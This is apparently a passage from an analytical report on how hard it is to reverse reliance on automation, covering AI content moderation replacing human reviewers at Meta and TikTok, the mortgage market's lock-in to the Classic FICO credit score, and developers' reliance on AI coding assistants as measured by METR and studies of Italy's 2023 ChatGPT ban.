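Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day would have seen a violent one about every five days before the change and about every four days just after it. By mid-2026, they would have seen more than one every two days. The new labelling accounts for an unknown part of that rise, so it can't all be attributed to the policy.

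### Whether platforms could simply moderate less

An obvious objection is that platforms may need so much automation only because they have promised to enforce so many rules. Meta's experience lends this some support. It began to tolerate more content and switched off some of its automated systems, and by its own figures the immediate effect on what people saw was small.

But Meta kept automated search for the content that does the most damage if missed. In the third quarter of 2025 its services sent over 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American centre that collects them, more than 1.6 million of which concerned shared or re-shared abuse images and videos. Meta cannot wait for users to report this material, because nobody reports it in a group whose members all want it. Scams also need automated search, because users often recognise them only after losing money. Meta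 removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone had reported them (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)). Spammers write with software, so a platform that relaxed its rules on spam would get more of it.

In the summer of 2025, Meta acknowledged that its effort to reduce moderation mistakes had increased violent content, and it tightened its enforcement guidance again. A platform can loosen its moderation of insults and borderline opinions, or tighten it again, within a quarter, but the automated search stays in place for everything else. A platform could also reduce the amount of moderation needed by limiting how much people post or how far strangers' posts spread, but it makes its money from both the posting and the spread.

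### Deadlines and European law

Legislation closes off much of what remains of that option. Under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, a platform must remove an item within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent, once the person shown makes a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, which in practice means using matching software.

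Neither law requires classifiers, and the EU regulation prohibits forcing platforms to use automated tools. The pressure to use them comes from short deadlines and uneven volume. Suppose a platform gets 12,000 reports a day and half of them arrive in four evening hours. A team that reads 500 an hour around the clock just keeps up. By the end of the evening it has a backlog of 4,000 reports, which takes eight hours to clear. That is no problem if the deadline is 24 hours. If the deadline is one hour, the team must read 1,200 an hour every evening, although only 300 an hour arrive during the rest of the day. Software can handle the evening peak without extra staff. A late removal can also bring a fine, while a wrong removal usually just annoys a user, so it is safer for the platform to set the threshold for removal low.

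Meta reports that local law in a few countries obliges it to restrict content automatically and at scale. Most of these restrictions are in Indonesia, where Meta restricted over 84 million items in the second half of 2024 under rules on online gambling. Its worldwide total of legal restrictions had fallen to 27 million by the second half of 2025, which is still about 150,000 a day. To reverse this automation and return the work to people, a platform would have to leave the country or persuade its legislature to change the law.

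The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) encourages automated moderation but also makes platforms disclose it. Platforms must act promptly on notices of illegal content, which favours software. They must also explain each removal to the user and send a copy of the explanation, without personal data, to a public database. In each explanation, they must say whether software found the post and whether software was used in deciding to remove it. If matching software finds a copied video and a person confirms the match, the detection is automated but the decision isn't, or not fully. A high share of automated detection is to be expected given the volume of posts, but a rising share of automated decisions means that people are giving up work they could still do.

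Platforms must also report regularly on how accurate their automated systems are, and the largest must state how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The reports have gaps. For example, Meta (2025) warned in its report on Facebook for January to June 2025 that it could not always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services.

The DSA bars platforms from deciding users' appeals solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. A large platform with European users therefore has to keep some people who can judge a post and serve as a fallback, however good the software becomes.

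### Platforms let their reviewers go

Outside that protected area the platforms are cutting reviewers fast. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI for more enforcement and rely less on contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these contractors include Accenture and that the new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In Meta's early tests one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. The new systems work in languages that 98 per cent of people online speak, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta plans for people to keep making the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against a disabled account and reports to the police. It promised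 in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to switch only where the AI had consistently performed better than its existing systems.

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, states that by June language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise that to nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Insiders told the newspaper that the main aim was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies. The models had learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so changing models was evidently easier than replacing the human reviewers will be.

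In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were left, some with half their former staff, and that other teams had disappeared. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they also said that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and that users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 per cent fewer mistakes and found 10 per cent more violations than people did.

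An AI moderator can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make more in some languages. Suppose people's error rates are the same in every language, and the AI makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes than people in the languages of nine tenths of the posts but 50 per cent more in the languages of the remaining tenth. It would then make 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall. There is little evidence from outside Meta. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report takedowns.

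TikTok is making similar cuts. In July 2026 it reduced its trust and safety staff for the second year running, in Singapore and reportedly also in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In August it began offering redundancy terms in Dublin, where it will have a net loss of about 300 jobs after creating 320 new ones (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). The closure of its Nashville office eliminated another 250 jobs, including those of moderators (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). Platforms are moving some moderation work to other places rather than to AI (Israel, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, 2026). But TikTok is turning to AI-first moderation while dismissed moderators fight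 the cuts, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

If Meta or TikTok decided next year that its AI was removing too much, it could raise the thresholds in an afternoon. But it could not call its reviewers back, as YouTube did in 2020, because many of them would be working elsewhere. It would have to find new contractors and train people in its rules and in the slang of dozens of countries.

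Platforms that rely on AI moderation might also be slower to notice mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of Meta's wrong removals, and Meta knew this because it checks samples of its own decisions. Human reviewers have labelled the samples behind its prevalence figures, but in March 2026 Meta said it had started using AI to help with that measurement too. If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, an insult they both miss stays up and isn't counted.

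## Credit scoring: scores written into rules and contracts

In the American mortgage market, lenders, investors, insurers and a regulator have all organised their work around one credit score, so a lender that finds a better score still has to supply the old one to everybody else. By contrast, a platform can change its moderation thresholds in an afternoon because nobody outside the company relies on them. The first credit scores were statistical formulas that few people would now call AI, but the market's dependence on them has grown over thirty years, and the first serious attempt to undo it is under way.

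### What a score computes

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to fall behind on a debt. In the United States, three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of what people owe, their credit limits and whether they pay on time. FICO, which makes the best-known score, compares old records with what happened afterwards to find which items in a file are associated with a payment at least 90 days late (Schnare 2018). It then reduces each file to one number, usually between 300 and 850.

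Developers commonly scale a score so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Take an invented scale on which 600 means that 15 people repay for every one who doesn't, and every 20 points doubles that:

odds of repayment = 15 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)

At a score of 620, the odds of repayment are 30 to 1, so about 3.2 per cent of borrowers default. At 660 they are 120 to 1, and about 0.8 per cent default. Another developer may also use a range of 300 to 850, but a 620 on its scale may mean odds of 20 to 1 or 40 to 1. Anyone who replaces one score with another must first find out which numbers correspond, and the correspondence can change over time.

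### How a lender's tool became a standard

Credit card companies and car lenders used scores long before mortgage lenders did. Mortgage underwriters, who decide on applications, read credit files line by line and applied rules of thumb, such as no more than two payments 30 days late in the past year. That changed because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and bundle them into securities for investors.

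In July 1995 Freddie Mac asked its lenders to add credit scores to their usual review, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Fannie Mae sent all its lenders an eight-page letter on credit scoring, according to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*. It promised not to judge lenders by scores alone when it reviewed loans they had already sold, but only until they had learned to use scores. Freddie Mac was already using scores in its quality checks, so American Banker concluded that lenders had no real alternative to using them.

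Fannie Mae's letter drew attention to loans that scored below 620. More than twenty years later, its underwriting software still required at least 620 for borrowers with a score, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2018). The agency, which now operates as US Federal Housing, regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and runs them as conservator. Since 2004 both companies had required particular versions of the FICO score, a different one from each credit bureau, which the industry calls Classic FICO.

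Other parties then came to depend on the same score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use it to set minimum requirements and fees, and report it to investors, who use it to estimate how many borrowers will default or repay early. Investors also agree to buy pools of mortgages before lenders have made all the loans, which lets borrowers fix an interest rate in advance. These sales need a standard description of loans that don't exist yet.

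A credit union that develops a score that predicts default better than Classic FICO can use it to decide whom to lend to, and can rely on it alone if it keeps its loans. If it sells them, it also needs Classic FICO, so the new score adds an expense without replacing the old score. Two large loan buyers imposed Classic FICO on their suppliers, and investors then fitted their own calculations to it, whereas buyers in Arthur's model arrive at a shared choice one at a time.

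The supplier of a required score can also raise its price. Bill Pulte, FHFA's director, said in September that FICO had increased its price by 1,800 per cent since 2020, according to *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). FICO now charges lenders in its preferred programme 10 dollars. That is very little on a loan of several hundred thousand dollars, so no single lender would rebuild its systems to avoid it.

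### Replacing Classic FICO

The main rival is VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus jointly own. Most of the dates below come from two of the regulator's chronologies, FHFA (2022) and FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026).

| Date | Step | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Freddie Mac asks lenders to use credit scores | |
| 2004 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require Classic FICO | 9 years |
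| 2014 | FHFA begins to consider newer scores | 10 years |
| May 2018 | Congress orders a process for approving competing scores | 4 years |
| August 2019 | FHFA issues the rule | 15 months |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T | 3 years |
| July 2025 | FHFA decides to accept VantageScore 4.0 alongside Classic FICO | almost 3 years |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use VantageScore 4.0 | 14 months |
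| September 2028 (target) | FICO 10T opens to all lenders and Classic FICO retires | 2 years |

When FHFA asked for opinions at the end of 2017, over 100 organisations and individuals replied. A central theme was that the trouble of running several scores would outweigh the benefits. Congress then passed its law, and FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) set out a four-phase approval process. FHFA expected the industry to need up to 24 months after an approval, but VantageScore 4.0 took 47 months from approval to general use. According to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*, the planned start moved from early 2024 to late 2025. In January 2025 FHFA dropped the date.

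Pulte got the project moving in July 2025 by reducing its scope. The 2022 plan would have required lenders to deliver both new scores with every loan, but they now choose VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO for each one. A pilot with 50 lenders ran from May 2026 to September, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened VantageScore to all lenders. FICO objects to how FHFA chose the models, citing heavily redacted documents in which, it says, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both recommended only FICO 10T.

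Lenders have since adopted VantageScore quickly. By the company's own figures, its score was used for more than 20 per cent of the mortgages that went into securities in October, up from 5 per cent in September (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). Fannie Mae reported that 37 per cent of the conventional applications in its software in September included the score, but some applications carry both scores and many never become loans. In mid-August two of the largest lenders, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket Mortgage, were each using VantageScore for over 30 per cent of the loans they sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while others lagged (Finkelstein, 2026, *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*).

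FICO 10T is further behind. FHFA is targeting December 2027 for a pilot and September 2028 for general use, when it plans to retire Classic FICO (Baynes 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). VantageScore has already released version 5.0.

As with Britain's coal wagons, change came through common control, because one agency runs both companies that set the standard. Even so, it took twelve years to get from the first review to a free choice of score.

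### What has to change along with the score

The score itself costs a few dollars, and most of the reversal cost comes from everything that people have fitted to it.

- **Pricing grids.** Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees according to the borrower's score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Until October 2026 lenders had to deduct 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Now both scores share one grid without the deduction.
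- **Default history.** Investors want to know how past loans with a given score turned out. Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files* covers about 30 million loans with the new scores, but none before 2013. The new models look at how a person's balances changed over time, and the bureaus have no consistent data of that kind for earlier years.
- **Validation.** The two companies test a model by itself and then inside their own systems, where they also check its effects on fair lending. Once they approve a score for buying loans, they must use it in every part of the purchase process that relies on a score, so they can't try it out in only one.
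- **Disclosures and contracts.** In June 2026 participants in the securities market were still working out comparisons with Classic FICO or setting interim rating policies, according to Sinnock (2026), in *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores*. For FICO 10T, the companies still have to update their underwriting and delivery software and the requirements for private mortgage insurers, as Once (2026), in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, reports.

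Default history is the hardest of these to supply. Hollier (2024) reports in *Industry Presses FHFA for Richer Historical Credit Score Data* that a coalition of trade groups told FHFA in 2024 that they could not accurately compare old and new scores without data from before the financial crisis. No one can produce that data, so nobody knows how VantageScore 4.0 would have ranked borrowers in 2008. Classic FICO was in use during a housing crash, and its rivals will not have a comparable record until another one occurs.

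Contracts had created another obstacle. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Joint Trade Letter to FHFA on Historical Data Publication* (2024), an agreement covering some of Fannie Mae's data barred investors from using its updated credit scores for "model validation, model benchmarking, or model calibration", a restriction the association called unworkable.

### The case for a single score

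Schnare defended the standard in 2018. She had been a senior executive at Freddie Mac when it introduced scores, and FICO funded her paper. She argued that a shared measure lets investors trade loans they have never examined, and that lenders given a choice of scores would pick whichever was higher. A higher score gets the lender a better price, while Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their investors carry the risk.

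A simple calculation supports her argument. Suppose two models are equally good, and each score is 20 points too high or 20 points too low with equal chances, independently of the other. If a lender always submits the higher score, that score will be 20 points too high in three cases out of four and 20 too low in the fourth, which averages to 10 points too high. On the invented scale above, the odds of repayment would look about 40 per cent better than they are. In reality both models use the same credit files and often make the same mistakes, so the effect should be smaller.

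FHFA has nevertheless adopted the arrangement she warned about, letting lenders choose either score for each loan. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage said that the lender had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Ali Ault, a loan originator with 23 years' experience, said that people with long credit histories, like her, tend to score lower on VantageScore. If lenders use the higher score for each borrower, average scores rise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could raise fees to compensate, but careful borrowers would then pay more too.

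Whether the delay did much harm is less clear. FHFA concluded in 2022 that both new models are more accurate than Classic FICO. But in 2018 it had expected only a limited gain, because the companies' underwriting software weighs income, savings and the loan itself. Fannie Mae's software uses the FICO score only to check that borrowers meet a minimum, not to assess risk. Like the QWERTY keyboard, Classic FICO may have been somewhat worse than the alternatives, but not by enough to justify the cost of changing earlier.

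### Scores and the judgement they replaced

The best argument for credit scores is that they replaced a poor method. Reviewing loan files by hand was subjective, and many people believed it put minority applicants at a disadvantage. Schnare cites several studies in which automated underwriting and scores let more people qualify, especially minority borrowers. Fannie Mae wrote to its lenders that loans with particularly low scores made up a small fraction of all loans but about half of all defaults.

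Neither finding settles how good the old underwriters were. Lenders have repayment records only for the people they accepted, and the applicants they turned down may have been just as reliable. A new comparison would also be unfair to the underwriters, because few of them have judged files without a score in the past thirty years.

Scores are also less informative about some people than others. About 45 million American adults had no score in the mid-2010s because their credit file was missing, too thin or too old. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals.

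VantageScore scores more people than FICO by dropping FICO's minimum requirements for the age of a credit file. Schnare quotes VantageScore's own accuracy figures for an earlier version, on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That version's accuracy was between 73 and 79 per cent overall but only about 55 per cent for newly scorable people. Its predictions were therefore weaker for the people the wider coverage was supposed to help, though still much better than chance.

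### Machine-learning models and reasons for refusal

Many lenders now also use machine-learning models, which use far more variables than a traditional score and find combinations of them. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and colleagues (2022) tested one on American mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?*. The model predicted default better than a conventional statistical model, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from its use.

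A lender's own machine-learning model is usually easier to replace than FICO, because investors and insurers don't refer to it. If a lender uses one for credit cards and keeps the debts, it can retrain the model next month. VantageScore 4.0 also uses machine learning, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cities where residents have the best credit* (2026), but it is becoming as hard to remove as its predecessor because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have put it in their rules.

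American law limits these models by requiring lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulation, a lender must send a rejected applicant an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days, and must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders must meet these requirements even if they consider their models too complex to explain.

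In a simple points system, the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant lost 70 points for late payments and 45 for high card balances, those are the first two reasons. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. For example, a model might put the risk of default at 2 per cent for someone with low balances and a long credit history, 3 per cent if only the balances are high, 3 per cent if only the history is short, and 12 per cent if both are true. High balances then add 1 percentage point to the risk if they are counted before the short history, and 9 if they are counted after it. A common method, Shapley values, averages over the possible orders and assigns 5 percentage points to each factor. Other methods can divide the increase differently, so the lender's choice of method can determine which reasons appear in the notice.

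The duty therefore favours simpler models and the established scores. FICO and VantageScore come with a list of the main factors that lowered each person's score, while a lender with its own model has to produce and defend the explanations itself.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then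 there must be safeguards, such as the right to have a person review a decision based on contract or consent.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a woman was refused a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. It held that she may demand an intelligible explanation of how the company used her data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims trade secrets, an authority or a court must weigh the competing interests.

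These rulings restrict scoring without ending it. A lender that treats a score as one factor among many may avoid the prohibition, but it then needs staff who sometimes disagree with the score. The EU's AI Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect fraud, and so adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

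### What lenders could still go back to

FHFA's 2019 rule allows Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to stop using outside credit scores, including FICO and VantageScore. Fannie Mae would then probably replace them by relying more on its own model, which has been part of its underwriting software since 2000 and specifically predicts mortgage arrears. Even when a person underwrites a loan, the lender can use Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, according to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*.

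Abandoning credit scores would require thousands of underwriters who can judge a credit file without one, and investors willing to buy loans based on those judgements. Neither FHFA nor the trade groups that negotiated with it over the new models have proposed this. One scoring model can be replaced with another, but if FHFA meets its targets, retiring Classic FICO will have taken fourteen years from the first review.

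For now, if VantageScore 4.0 turns out to misjudge some borrowers, a lender can use Classic FICO for its next loan. After September 2028, the lender's only alternative would be FICO 10T, which, like VantageScore 4.0, has never been through a housing crash.

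## Coding assistants: developers who will not work without them

Developers switch between AI coding assistants often and easily, because no investor or regulator has fitted its rules to a particular one, as the mortgage market did with Classic FICO. But some are unwilling to go back to writing code without any AI, and turned down an offer of 50 dollars an hour from the American research group METR to do half their tasks without it. They may be locked in, or they may have found a faster way to work and see no reason to give it up.

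### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot, an early and popular assistant, at first only completed the line or block of code that a developer was typing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT could write a whole function from a description, but the developer had to copy it into the program and test it. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do more of the work themselves. An agent told to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page finds the relevant files, changes them and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it reads the error messages and tries again.

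With autocomplete, a developer accepts or rejects a few lines at a time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes how a developer using an agent may have to understand changes across many files, follow work through many steps, answer permission requests and decide when to intervene.

The models behind these tools are also improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

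Estimates of use are high but rough, such as the figure in the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found that half regularly used Claude Code, and that respondents had used agents for only seven months on average. Most had not been invited at random, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so keen users are probably overrepresented.

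The share of code that AI writes is harder to establish. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes to a program) at about 4 per cent. The full share must be larger, because this figure covers only one agent and misses any AI-written code that developers saved under their own names.

### METR's two experiments

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from the first half of 2025 in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models.

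The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had saved them 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. They lost time steering the AI, waiting for it and repairing its errors, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026).

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. They described each task before the random draw, as in the first experiment.

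| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Both later intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with either a substantial saving or a small loss.

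In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

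In an invented example, a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens six of them to 9.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each. If the developer keeps those four out of the experiment, METR measures a saving of 4 per cent. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts the time from 100 hours to 61.6, a saving of 38 per cent. METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it regards its estimates of the time saved as a likely lower bound.

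Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who did something else while an agent ran found it hard to report how long either task had taken.

METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50 between the two experiments. Someone who won't give up AI for 50 dollars might well do it for 150. The tools improved over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed to the refusals. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered most. It could test this by offering randomly chosen groups of developers different rates for working without AI.

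METR repeated its study of coding assistants, but the result was hard to interpret because some developers refused to work without them. The Next Web wrote, incorrectly, that the refusals had prevented METR from repeating the study.

In November 2026 METR piloted a design that avoids refusals by having everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to make a script run faster using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The design can compare models, but it can't show what people would lose by working without one, which a firm considering withdrawing AI needs to know. METR could still compare people with and without AI on a set task, but it may have to pay more to recruit them.

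### When Italy banned ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. Some Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, though ChatGPT had been released only four months earlier.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. From the change in Italian users' activity after the ban, they subtracted the change in the other two countries over the same days, to remove the effect of anything that affected all three. Their main finding was that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered.

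The drop was in releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to download. On a normal day about 2.4 per cent of users published one, and the ban roughly halved that share. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and their other activity showed no clear change. It had disappeared by the third business day. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had spent the first two business days finding a way round the block.

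A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users and four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant change in overall output, though users closed fewer issues, the reported faults and requests on a project's to-do list. Less experienced users (those with newer accounts) were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023, and beginners may have spent more time on its mistakes than it saved them.

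Four days may be too short to see much of the ban's effect. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4 per cent and developers' uptake of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky saw in the first days. When ChatGPT returned, reviews and discussions of other people's code rose by 9.6 per cent.

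A loss of 6 per cent over four weeks is noticeable but not crippling, though the ban was more a test of switching tools than of working without them. Copilot, which many programmers used, stayed available throughout, and so did the chatbots Claude and Bard. The ban also came before agents. For both reasons, we can't infer from it what would happen to a team that had to do without every AI tool in 2026.

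### Preference or dependence

The developers who turned METR down may have been right. If AI cuts a 20-hour job to two hours, refusing to do it by hand is no more a sign of dependence than an accountant refusing to work without a spreadsheet. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

But a developer's preference is weak evidence of speed. In the first experiment, participants were slower with AI but believed they were faster, even after finishing. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the same months when it was slowing down the developers in the trial. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed. METR's staff, who knew the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

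The median respondent also said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and the profit from faster work goes mostly to employers.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The engineers thought they had become more productive, but concentration and mental effort had suffered. They were spending less time writing code and more time directing and correcting the AI. Their answers suggest that developers don't prefer AI because it makes the work more pleasant.

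de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 software practitioners about their use and distinguished three things that people easily confuse. Dependence is routine use of a tool because it helps, overreliance is trusting it more than it deserves, and addiction is use that a person can't control. Most answers described dependence. Some respondents turned to AI before documentation or colleagues, although they still checked what it produced, and few described anything like addiction. Reliance can also fall. In the survey for *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3 per cent of developers said that theirs had grown since they first used the tools, and 14.5 per cent said that it had shrunk.

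None of this shows whether the developers who refused could still work well by hand, since they produced nothing to measure. An experiment like the one that paid Google users to try Bing could test this. Researchers would pay a random group of developers enough to work without AI for a month and compare them with colleagues who kept it. If their output dropped in the first week and recovered by the fourth, they had only needed to readjust. If it stayed low, either the tool had been raising their output that much or they had lost skill. Comparing their output with what they produced before they adopted AI would help to separate the two. METR has suggested a similar experiment, in which some of the people who name a price for giving up AI would go without it for a month.

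### Changing tools

Within six months, 82 per cent of the 95 engineers who answered both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys had changed the set of assistants they used. The average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9, so people were adding tools at least as often as swapping them. The share using Copilot fell from 70 to 58 per cent, as did the share using ChatGPT. Although the tools changed, the share who used an assistant every day stayed about the same, at 57 per cent in the first survey and 61 per cent in the second. Vella and Blincoe questioned only current users, however, so anyone who had given up AI in the meantime would not appear in the second survey.

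Developers can switch coding assistants easily because their code is stored in ordinary text files that Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex can all read. A freelancer can try a rival the same evening, but a company takes longer because it has to compare products, get approval from its security and legal staff, and usually run a small trial.

Developers who switch coding tools may still be using the same model. The developers in METR's first experiment worked in Cursor, but Claude wrote the code, so someone who moved from Cursor to Claude Code might have changed only the program around the model. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies below the level of the tool, where the question is who controls the means of producing software.

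Rising bills put pressure on companies' reliance on AI in 2026. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending had not led to a measurable increase in projects or productivity, as The Next Web reported. Amazon closed an internal ranking of employees by AI use because some were running agents needlessly to climb it. Salesforce expected to spend 300 million dollars on Anthropic's models, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, wanted software that would send easier jobs to cheaper models. That would replace the more expensive models for some jobs, but AI would still do the work.

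### Giving up AI altogether

Employers have a weaker case for keeping AI than their developers' enthusiasm suggests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it late or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review). But the number of completed pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. The extra code got stuck in review, where colleagues took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of it back.

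Chen and Stratton also found no significant fall in the number of engineers, though their data can't rule out a fall of up to about 14 per cent. Most firms therefore still have the staff to fall back on, unlike Meta with its reviewers. Researchers have begun to test in trials whether those engineers keep their skills.

A team that stops using AI would also have to maintain the code AI has written. The share of engineers who named maintainability as their chief worry about AI code rose from 3 to 19 per cent between Vella and Blincoe's surveys, and it was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of respondents named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem. One interviewee admitted to sometimes submitting AI code without adequate review. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees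 made sure they understood unfamiliar work before delegating it, but 15 of them asked AI to explain it, and only six consulted documentation or other references.

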